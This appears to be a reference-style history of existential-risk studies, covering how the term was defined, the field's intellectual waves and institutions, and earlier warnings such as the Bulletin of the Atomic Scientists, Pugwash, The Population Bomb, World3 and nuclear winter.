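# The history and institutions of existential-risk studies

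## What is existential-risk studies?

Existential-risk studies is the academic field that examines events which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its researchers treat nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a single class of risk. They ask how likely such events are, how they might unfold, and how people could prevent or survive them.

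Worries of this kind are older than the field. By 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb were warning the public, and in later decades others warned of environmental dangers, mostly one at a time. Beard and Torres (2024), whose *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* covers the field's history up to 2020, date the unified subject to a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated all such dangers together. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later opened at Cambridge. From about 2009, effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, brought the field money and recruits. AI gradually became the field's main concern. Oxford closed Bostrom's institute in 2024, but by then other institutions were working in the field.

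### Three definitions and one dictatorship

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. Endurable risks include car theft (personal), a recession in one country (local) and the thinning of the ozone layer (global). Terminal risks include a fatal car crash (personal) and genocide (local). Bostrom used the term "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, and defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

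People can survive an existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists two kinds besides extinction: civilisation might collapse and never recover, or it might continue permanently in a terrible form with little or no value. He defines an existential risk more briefly than Bostrom does, as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, defined an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Value" here means whatever people care about and want in the world.

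Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that their definition and Bostrom's often agree on what counts as an existential risk. In one imagined case, a dictatorship takes over the whole world and uses mass surveillance to crush every revolt. On the day it takes power, humanity has a 1 percent chance of ever getting free. Three centuries later, the regime does collapse, and civilisation recovers completely. The two definitions disagree on whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe, and the case also raises a problem for Ord's later wording.

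By Bostrom's wording, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, at least in hindsight, because the regime curtailed humanity's potential drastically but not permanently. He likewise classed a "Nazi-style Reich" that lasts a decade as an endurable risk, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. The takeover would still have been an existential *risk* beforehand, since Bostrom requires only some chance of permanent ruin, judged by the knowledge of the time. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people then feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, which later turned out to be physically impossible.

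Under the expected-value definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. Suppose humanity's future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover, life under a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, and escape would restore the full 100. With a 1 percent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 1. The takeover therefore destroyed 99 of the 100 units, and the regime's collapse three centuries later does not change that. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would treat the escape as a separate event, an "existential eucatastrophe" (a word they take from Tolkien), after which the future has a much higher expected value than before.

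If the chance of escape had instead been 90 percent, the takeover would have caused a loss of only 10 units and would hardly qualify, even though the three centuries that followed could be identical. Whether it qualifies also depends on what counts as a "large" fraction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent is also reasonable.

Ord's definition doesn't clearly settle whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. He includes cases where "there remains some remote chance of recovery", in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. A 1 percent chance is surely remote, so the takeover looks like a catastrophe on the day it happens. But Greaves notes that Ord also intends the loss to be permanent, and in this history it was not. Ord deliberately left open how the range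 of possible futures determines "potential". If potential means the best future still possible, even a 1 percent chance of escape leaves it intact, and the takeover was never a catastrophe. Greaves rejects that reading for this reason. She concludes that a definition based on potential, properly spelled out, amounts to one based on expected value.

The expected-value approach also has odd results. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The sadist then dies, the victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, this would lower expected value as much as extinction, but leave humanity's later future untouched. She suggests that one might add a permanence condition to exclude such cases.

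The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the sum. Suppose that a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, and the public finds out years later. The public's estimate of the future's value falls sharply when it finds out, but the damage happened long before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards probabilities based on the available evidence, and she avoids treating the discovery as the catastrophe by asking what an event would cause instead of what it would reveal.

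Someone deciding what to prevent doesn't need to settle many of these questions of definition first. A world dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape would be worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, whether or not historians later classed it as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition remains the standard one. He later added the word "premature" to "extinction", which was sensible because the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity if nothing else does.

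### Global catastrophic risk

The field's other main term, global catastrophic risk, is broader and covers any risk of very great harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity recovers. The phrase became prominent through *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. The editors set the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, according to *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review by Sundaram and Mani (2025) for the United Nations disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council.

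Later writers set much higher thresholds. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population, which today would mean some 800 million people, eighty times the 2008 figure. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25 percent, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, because they wanted a category for disasters without historical precedent. The choice of threshold determines whether recent history contains any examples. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million by upper estimates, so it passes the 2008 threshold only on the higher figure. The 1918 influenza passes it easily if it killed 100 million, the highest estimate, but that was only 5.4 percent of the people then alive. Neither pandemic reaches the 10 percent threshold. Sundaram and Mani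 rightly call the round numbers arbitrary, though the 10 percent figure is still used as shorthand.

Researchers usually treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks. This works for nuclear war and pandemics but less well for some unusual cases. For example, Ord would count an irrevocable decision to give up all further technological progress as an existential catastrophe, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has now. Such a decision need not kill anyone, so a definition based on a minimum number of deaths would exclude it.

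### The field and its neighbours

The research field, the effective altruism movement, the AI safety community and the donors overlap so much that outsiders easily mistake them for a single group.

The research field consists of people who study and publish on existential and global catastrophic risks. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) maps the field through its literature, which ranges from philosophy and psychology to climate modelling and agriculture. Someone who studies how a volcanic eruption near busy shipping lanes and undersea cables could cause worldwide damage belongs to this field, regardless of their views on charity or computers.

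Effective altruism is a movement of people who want to do as much good as they can. Its members first focused on global poverty, and many still give part of their income to fight malaria and have no interest in human extinction. Others adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, which made reducing existential risk an obvious cause for them. Beard and Torres judged, without a count, that around 2020 longtermist effective altruists made up a large portion of the field's scholars, "maybe a significant majority".

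The AI safety community works on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing them from causing serious harm. Some of its members came from existential-risk studies. Others are computer scientists with no professional interest in other risks, such as asteroids or plagues. Within existential-risk studies, AI is one of many dangers, though it now gets the most attention.

Donors are the fourth group. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded work in all three of the other groups and causes unrelated to any of them. Distinguishing funders from scholars matters when judging the research. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that some scholars held back criticism of effective altruism, or of the field itself, for fear of losing funding.

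### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, or research paradigms in the sense of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. They tell the waves apart by how researchers define their terms, what they value, how they classify risks and which methods they use.

The transhumanist wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Bostrom combined it with a form of utilitarianism that adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so that a long future full of flourishing people (or their enhanced successors) is worth vastly more than a short one. On this view, the worst thing about a catastrophe is the loss of that future. These researchers studied each danger by tracing the steps from its cause to the disaster. For example, a nuclear war starts firestorms, which put soot into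 the stratosphere, where it blocks sunlight and causes famine. Preventing one of these steps would stop the disaster. Beard and Torres object that this method works only where a few fairly simple routes lead to the disaster.

Researchers in the effective altruist and longtermist wave dropped the commitment to transhumanism but kept the aim of creating as much value as possible. They put probabilities on events even where evidence was thin, surveyed experts, built simple models and compared expected values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition came from this wave. These researchers also ranked problems by how important, neglected and tractable they were. This drew many of them to AI safety, where they thought an extra researcher or dollar would achieve more than in, say, nuclear security, whether or not they considered AI the most likely cause of catastrophe.

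In the systems wave, people from the earth sciences, disaster studies and public policy began to ask what makes humanity vulnerable as well as what might strike it. Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed a scheme for this in 2018. Under their scheme, for example, an asteroid impact causes a global catastrophe only if people have failed to deflect the asteroid, the dust spreads around the planet, and the food system breaks down without sunlight. Each condition offers a separate place to intervene, and a more robust food supply would also help against volcanoes and nuclear winter. Other scholars added that a society with deep enough weaknesses might succumb to a fairly small shock.

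Researchers in this wave also hold a range of ethical views and need not agree that anyone should maximise future value. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, argued that a catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to living people. She complained that the field preferred "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to slow and messy ones such as soil erosion and overpopulation. Many of these researchers have also stopped worrying about exact definitions and simply write about extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

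Beard and Torres both took part in the history their scheme describes, and they say so. Torres (2015) had already criticized Bostrom's definition in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*. The systems wave, as the chapter presents it, includes Torres's later work on people who might deliberately or accidentally destroy the world. Beard has also published work in the systems style, on how climate change could contribute to global catastrophe. Their criticisms of the earlier waves are therefore partly criticisms of rivals or of their own earlier views.

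Beard and Torres caution that the waves are not close-knit schools, that many scholars moved between them, and that no wave replaced the one before. For example, they put Bostrom at the start of the transhumanist wave, but discuss his later classification of civilisation's vulnerabilities alongside the systems work. Even there, they complain that he still thinks mainly in terms of hazards. Sundaram and Mani, summarising the same scheme, place him in the second wave.

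Jehn and colleagues grouped publications by shared references rather than by outlook, so their results offer a partial check on Beard and Torres's proposal. Up to 2010 they found mostly foundational and governance papers, then a wider spread of topics, with a distinct group on food security from 2015. Writing on transhumanism still forms a separate group. The field seems to have kept adding subjects without giving up the old ones. We can't tell from shared references whether its members also changed their ethics, which is the bolder half of the proposal.

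### Main events, 1945–2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1945 | Manhattan Project scientists found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which adds its Doomsday Clock in 1947 |
| 1955 | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warn that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race |
| 1972 | The Club of Rome publishes *The Limits to Growth*, with computer models of population, resources and pollution |
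| 1983 | Carl Sagan and four colleagues publish their study of nuclear winter |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks" |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2008 | Bostrom and Ćirković publish *Global Catastrophic Risks* |
| 2009 | Toby Ord co-founds Giving What We Can, an early effective altruist organisation |
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk begins at Cambridge (Sundaram and Mani, who work there, give 2011) |
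| 2014 | The Future of Life Institute begins work in the United States; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2020 | Ord publishes *The Precipice* |
| 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruist causes, collapses |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 2024 | Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute |
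| 2025 | Open Philanthropy renames itself Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | The *Bulletin* sets the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet |

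## Who studied threats to humanity before the field existed?

For most of history nobody studied human extinction, because hardly anyone thought it could happen. Novelists and astronomers took up the idea in the decades around 1800. After 1945 physicists organised against nuclear war, and from the late 1960s biologists and computer modellers forecast famine and industrial collapse. Nearly all of them worked on one danger at a time.

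### How extinction became thinkable

People have always told stories about the end of the world, but in nearly all of them someone survives, the dead live on elsewhere, or the gods begin again. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces a newer idea, that humans might vanish forever, for no reason, while the universe continued without them. Ancient philosophers did not accept this idea because they believed that nature eventually replaces whatever it loses. Lucretius, for example, wrote of humankind perishing but believed that time restores everything lost. By the seventeenth century, astronomers accepted that whole planets could perish, but they generally assumed that the universe was full of other inhabited worlds, so the end of this one seemed to matter little.

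Fossils slowly persuaded naturalists that species could go extinct. Medieval scholars took fossils for "jokes of nature", stones that happened to look like animals, according to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, a summary of his work by the podcast Hear This Idea. Later naturalists recognised them as the remains of living things, many of which matched no known species. The English naturalist John Ray insisted that those species still lived in some unexplored part of the world. As Beard and Torres recount, the French zoologist Georges Cuvier made this hard to believe by showing that elephant-like bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Explorers were unlikely to have overlooked herds of such animals. By 1800 Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species.

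Animals could die out, but most scholars still put humans in a category of their own. Beard and Torres credit Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with ending that separation. Moynihan thinks early evolutionary theory also made people complacent, since many Victorians saw evolution as progress and worried more about humanity degenerating than disappearing.

Darwin's part is easy to exaggerate. In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that the loss of the Earth would end our species irreversibly, and in 1773 the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet striking it. These writers knew of no danger that seemed both deadly enough and near enough to act on. Beard and Torres note that until after 1950, the eventual running-down of the universe was the only mechanism scientists agreed could kill everyone.

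Poets and novelists imagined the end of humanity without an agreed account of what might cause it. Ash from the violent eruption of Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, in April 1815 spoiled the next summer in Europe. In July 1816, Byron imagined the sun going out in his poem *Darkness*. People burn palaces, huts and forests for light, then starve and eat one another, and no god intervenes. The last two survivors of a great city, who are enemies, meet at the embers of an altar and die of horror at the sight of each other's faces. Byron is also reported to have wondered aloud whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet, an early form of the idea now called planetary defence.

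Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) follows Lionel, who watches a plague kill everyone else near the end of the twenty-first century. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville had published a novel on the same theme in 1805, in which humanity dwindles through infertility. Moynihan credits Shelley with the first proper depiction of an existential catastrophe because in her book the rest of nature survives the end of humanity.

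In *The Extinction Of Man*, an essay he collected in 1897, H. G. Wells argues that humans could die out, pointing out that the great reptiles had once seemed just as secure. He proposes four possible successors or destroyers: giant land crabs, man-eating octopuses, African ants freed from their natural enemies, and a plague that kills "the entire hundred" per cent. The plague has held up best as a prediction. Wells also claims that every dominant animal's complete ascendancy came just before its overthrow, but dinosaurs dominated the land for well over a hundred million years.

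Wells had more influence through his other books. *Anticipations* (1901) helped found the academic field of futures studies. *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, a year before he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In 1979, another science-fiction writer, Isaac Asimov, published the first book-length non-fiction survey of the whole range of possible catastrophes.

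Moynihan tells this history as a triumph of Enlightenment reason. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, objects that the word "eugenics" never appears in the 424 pages of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, although British eugenicists between the wars wrote constantly about extinction and collapse. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. Harper argues that eugenics has returned among present-day existential-risk researchers under names such as "bioenhancement" and "transhumanism", and that Moynihan himself wants to rehabilitate it, though he says he does not mean to portray these researchers as villains. The historical evidence in his review does not contradict Moynihan's chronology, but it shows that some of the first people who wanted to manage the survival of the species also wanted to decide who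 should have children. These two aims appeared together again after the Second World War in the literature on overpopulation.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, first tried to influence their government in private. In June 1945 a group at the University of Chicago produced the Franck report, which predicted a costly nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise attack on Japan, two months before the attack took place.

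Members of the same circle then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to reach the public. Its first issue appeared four months after the bombings. Beard and Bronson (2023) write in *A Brief History of Existential Risk and the People Who Worked to Mitigate It* that the founders thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure, and that education was the best way to create it. The magazine now names Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer among its founders. The Chicago scientists did most of the early work, above all the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-wrote the Franck report and edited the magazine for decades.

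In late 1945, local groups of Manhattan Project scientists, including many of the *Bulletin*'s founders, formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. They put its office in Washington so that its members could lobby Congress.

The Federation has the clearer evidence of success. In the autumn of 1945 Congress was considering the May-Johnson bill, which would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy. Scientists travelled to Washington to testify against it and brief legislators. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian commission. The scientists had allies, including President Truman, who came to support civilian control, but they had lobbied the decision-makers for a specific outcome and got it. They failed in their larger aim, international control of atomic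 energy, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan at the United Nations.

The *Bulletin*'s influence is harder to judge. Beard and Bronson claim that the movement it helped to start had a "powerful effect" on the world's nuclear order. Bronson was running the *Bulletin* when she wrote this, and their chapter does not separate the magazine's effect from that of other events in the early Cold War. The *Bulletin* gave scientists a place to argue in public about weapons policy, but nobody has convincingly shown whether its readers then changed what governments did.

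### The Doomsday Clock

The *Bulletin*'s best-known contribution, the Doomsday Clock, began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf, who was married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a clock face with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. Midnight stood for catastrophe, and she chose seven minutes because it looked right on the page.

The Clock was first moved in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the editor, Rabinowitch, reset it to three minutes to midnight. He made such decisions himself until he died in 1973. The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board has made them since, and now does so every year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The members discuss the year's events and agree on a setting without using a formula or estimating a probability, so the Clock records their expert judgement of whether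 matters have improved or worsened.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) announced the clock's latest setting, 85 seconds to midnight, on 27 January 2026, down from 89 seconds. CBS News reported in *"Doomsday Clock" moves to 85 seconds to midnight* that the board's chair, the physicist Daniel Holz, cited more aggressive behaviour by the major powers, the coming expiry of the last strategic arms treaty between the United States and Russia, record levels of carbon dioxide, and AI. The board is expected to announce the next setting in January 2027.

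The Clock's settings are not directly comparable across decades. It stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the first tests of hydrogen bombs, and at 17 in 1991, after the Cold War. Those settings were about nuclear war. The board has since added climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies, so the 2026 setting of 85 seconds does not mean that nuclear war is more likely than it was in 1953. The Clock also does not track short crises. It stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the most dangerous fortnight of the Cold War, and the *Bulletin* moved it back to 12 in 1963. The editor could not have known everything that had happened, because the story of the officer who stopped a Soviet submarine commander from using a nuclear weapon during the crisis was largely unknown until 2002.

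The Clock attracts newspaper coverage every January, but no study seems to have shown that it changes government policy. Alexandra Bell, the *Bulletin*'s president, says that whenever the hands have moved back, scientists were working on solutions and the public was demanding action. This may well be true, but it is evidence for the influence of scientists and protesters rather than of the Clock, which moved afterwards.

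### Russell, Einstein and Pugwash

In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The scale of the fallout suggested that a large nuclear war might kill people far from any target. The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement on the danger, and Albert Einstein signed it days before he died. Nine other scientists and intellectuals also signed, including Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes genetic mutations.

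Russell released the manifesto in London in July 1955. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", with most victims dying slowly of disease. The signatories asked governments to acknowledge that war could no longer serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully. Governments did neither, at least at first. The manifesto's main effect was on other scientists from both sides of the Cold War, whom it invited to meet.

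Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project before the bomb was finished, organised the first such meeting in 1957. Twenty-two scientists, including Americans and Soviets, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid their costs. The Pugwash Conferences have continued since. Participants attend as private individuals and talk behind closed doors, so they can explore ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer. Many later advise their governments.

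Beard and Bronson credit Pugwash with vital background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but they don't show how it contributed. Its influence is easier to trace in the test ban talks, which the political scientist Matthew Evangelista discusses in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). The negotiators were stuck on underground tests because the Americans wanted inspectors to check suspicious tremors and the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference proposed sealed automatic stations that would record earthquakes and explosions without a foreign crew. Within months the Soviet government put the idea forward in the official talks. The two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

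Beard and Bronson take the slow spread of nuclear weapons as a sign that policy works, which seems right. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy to expect at least eight new nuclear powers within ten years, and Kennedy thought there might be 25 nuclear states by the end of the 1970s. Only ten states have ever developed the weapons, and one, South Africa, gave them up. It is less clear how much of this was due to scientists. American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and superpower pressure all discouraged countries from building bombs, and Kennedy's figure may have been too high.

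The Nobel committee gave Rotblat and Pugwash the Peace Prize in 1995. Russell had earlier lost patience with quiet persuasion. He helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a conventional pressure group, and then the Committee of 100, whose members deliberately broke the law because, he explained, newspapers were losing interest in lawful protest.

### The Population Bomb

Environmental warnings also spread from specialists to the public. In 1948 William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* warned that soil erosion and population growth might bring down civilisation. Beard and Torres find both books full of racial prejudice, which supports Harper's point about the origins of such fears. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on chemical pesticides such as DDT, was more scientifically careful and had a clearer result. The United States banned most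 uses of DDT ten years later.

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He doubted that India could ever feed itself. The book sold about two million copies and made him a regular guest on American television.

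Famine on the predicted scale did not come. Hunger killed several million people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, often partly because of war or bad government, but not hundreds of millions. World population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and the food supply per person has risen. Plant breeders had developed short, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and India already had a record wheat harvest in 1968. By 1970 it was growing about 20 million tonnes of wheat a year, up from 12 million in 1965.

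Ehrlich's warning is unlikely to have helped prevent the disaster, because Norman Borlaug had begun breeding the crucial wheat in Mexico in the 1940s and Indian farmers were already planting it when the book appeared. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, his uncredited co-author, replied that the book's scenarios were aids to thought and that he had said none would come true as described. That is correct about the scenarios, which have their own chapter, but the opening prediction was not one of them, and he had stated it without conditions.

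The false alarm about population also did harm when governments acted on it. India's government, under pressure from foreign lenders to slow population growth, sterilised about 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under duress. Ehrlich's book was one of many influences behind that pressure, so it would be unfair to blame him for the whole campaign.

### The Limits to Growth and World3

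A more sophisticated forecast appeared four years after Ehrlich's book. The Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, scientists and officials founded by Aurelio Peccei and Alexander King, commissioned a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to model the world's future. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*, which sold millions of copies.

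They started with some arithmetic about mines. Suppose that known reserves of a metal would last *s* years at the present rate of use. If use grows by a fraction *r* every year, the reserves will run out sooner. To find out when, call present annual use *U*. After *t* years, use has grown to *U*e^(*rt*), and adding this up over *T* years gives *U*(e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. The reserves are gone when that total equals *sU*. Cancelling *U* and solving for *T* gives:

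*T* = ln(1 + *rs*) / *r*

The book used chromium as its example. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use, but use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. With *r* = 0.026 and *s* = 420, the reserves would last ln(*rs* + 1)/*r* = ln(11.92)/0.026, or about 95 years, which is less than a quarter as long.

Finding more chromium helps less than one might expect. With five times the reserves, *s* is 2,100 years and *T* is only 154. The book gives the same calculation for other resources:

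| Resource | Years at constant use | Annual growth in use | Years with growth | Years with growth and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 2.6% | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 4.1% | 111 | 150 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |

The formula is correct, but known reserves are a poor guide to how much of a metal exists. Companies look for only enough ore to last a few decades, since there is little point in paying to find copper that nobody will mine until 2150. When the price rises, they look harder, and poorer ores become worth mining. The world did not run out of gold by 1981 or petroleum by 1992, dates that a careless reader of the table might have taken as predictions.

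World3, the computer model behind the book, did not depend on this table. It treats the world as one economy, without countries, and follows five main quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. It calculates how each quantity affects the others over a short period, updates them all and repeats.

Some of these effects form loops. In a reinforcing loop, growth causes more growth. For example, people invest part of what factories produce in new factories, which then produce more. Factories in World3 last 14 years on average, so about 7 percent of industrial capital wears out each year. Capital grows exponentially as long as investment exceeds that loss.

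In a balancing loop, growth creates the conditions that stop it. Industry uses up the richest and most accessible ores first, and the remaining ores take more machinery to extract. In World3, extraction takes up 5 percent of industrial capital while resources are plentiful, 10 percent when half are gone, and 50 percent when only 30 percent remain.

This can quickly reverse the growth. Suppose the world has 100 units of capital, and it takes three units to produce one unit of output a year, as World3 assumes. While resources are plentiful, extraction takes 5 units of capital and the other 95 produce about 32 units of output. Replacing worn-out factories takes about 7 of those, or 23 percent. When only 30 percent of the resources remain, extraction takes 50 units of capital, the other 50 produce about 17 units of output, and replacement takes 43 percent. Farms, hospitals and consumers need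 the rest, and if they get so much that investment falls below replacement, capital shrinks. Output then falls further and leaves less for investment, through the same loop that drove growth.

This is roughly what happens in the "standard run", in which the modellers assumed that the relationships of 1900 to 1970 would continue without major changes and that resources would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industrial output and food per person rise into the early twenty-first century and then fall. Population keeps growing for a while, because a generation of young people has yet to have children, and then falls as food shortages and poor medical care raise the death rate. In 2014, Graham Turner, an Australian physicist who has compared World3 with the data several times, read the graph as showing output per person falling from about 2015 and population from about 2030.

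The modellers then tried to avoid the collapse. When they doubled the resources in the model, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Better technology alone only postponed collapse in their runs. They achieved stability only by also limiting population and industrial capital, and even this failed if they delayed the policies until 2000.

### How the forecasts fared

Economists attacked the book at once. World3 has no prices, so scarcity does not encourage anyone to use less of a resource or look for a substitute. *Models of Doom* (1973), by Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex, showed that the collapse disappeared if resource discovery, recycling and pollution control each improved by a percent or two every year. The collapse therefore depended heavily on assumptions about technology, which nobody could check from the data of the time, though this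 does not prove that such progress will continue.

The economist Julian Simon argued that resources become cheaper in the long run because people respond to scarcity by inventing things, and he offered to bet on it. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They notionally bought 200 dollars' worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher ten years later, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower. By 1990 the world had gained more than 800 million people, yet all five metals had become cheaper. The original 1,000 dollars' worth would have cost about 424 dollars after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

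Simon was right about the decade, but he had some luck. Metal prices were high in 1980, and in 1985 a cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. Katherine Kiel and colleagues calculated in 2010 that Ehrlich would have won in most of the ten-year periods since 1900. The bet is therefore weak evidence about long-run scarcity, and even weaker evidence about whether civilisation will survive. Ehrlich later offered Simon a broader bet on measures such as global temperature and the area of tropical forest, but Simon turned it down because he wanted to bet on human welfare itself. Ehrlich still made a mistake in accepting the original terms if he thought metal prices were a bad measure, and his accepting them suggests that in 1980 he expected prices to rise.

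World3 has been more accurate than Ehrlich's famine forecast, though less accurate than some of its supporters claim. *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 resembled the standard run more closely than the runs with better technology or deliberate stabilisation. In 2020, Gaya Herrington, then an analyst at the accounting firm KPMG, compared newer data with a 2004 version of the model and found that two scenarios fitted best. In one, resources are twice as large as in the standard run and pollution causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technological progress prevents the collapse, although industrial output still declines.

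The data fitted both scenarios about equally well, so Herrington could not determine from them whether a collapse was coming. This is the main difficulty with all such comparisons. World3's scenarios are similar for the twentieth century, when nearly everything grew, and diverge mainly after growth stops, so a model can match decades of growth and still be quite wrong about what ends it.

In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to match the historical data as closely as possible, then ran the model forward. It still overshot and collapsed, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than before. But the team kept the equations that connect depletion, pollution and capital, which produce the collapse, and better parameters cannot show that those equations are right. The dates in the original standard run, at least, look too early, because world output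 per person kept growing after 2015, except in the pandemic year of 2020.

The modellers have always replied that they never made predictions. They wrote in 1972 that their graphs showed how the system tends to behave and did not give exact values for particular years. This is a good answer to the claim that they predicted gold would run out by 1981. But they also concluded that growth would certainly stop within a hundred years if nothing major changed, which is a bold conditional prediction. It has until 2072 to come true, and its defenders could always say that something major had changed.

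### The nuclear-winter campaign of 1983

Ehrlich also took part in the next major scientific warning, which concerned nuclear war. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* had brought the possibility of extinction by nuclear war to a wide readership in 1982. The following year, with the superpowers' arms race at its height, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool much of the Earth after a nuclear war. The group decided to publicize its findings before a journal published them.

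Sagan described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with millions of readers, on 30 October. The next day he presented them at a conference in Washington, where Ehrlich spoke about the effects on living things. The organisers had hired a public-relations firm for the event. The scientific paper appeared in *Science* on 23 December, nearly eight weeks later.

Some colleagues complained that the campaign bypassed the normal checks. This was only partly fair, because about a hundred scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting in April, but others had to answer journalists' questions about calculations they had not seen. Sagan and his co-authors could reply that a few weeks mattered if governments were planning a war without understanding its consequences. But the speed of the campaign meant that the public first heard the idea in its most dramatic form. It also meant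 that when the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published estimates of much milder cooling in 1986, critics could present an ordinary scientific revision as the exposure of a political campaign.

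## How did separate dangers become one field of research?

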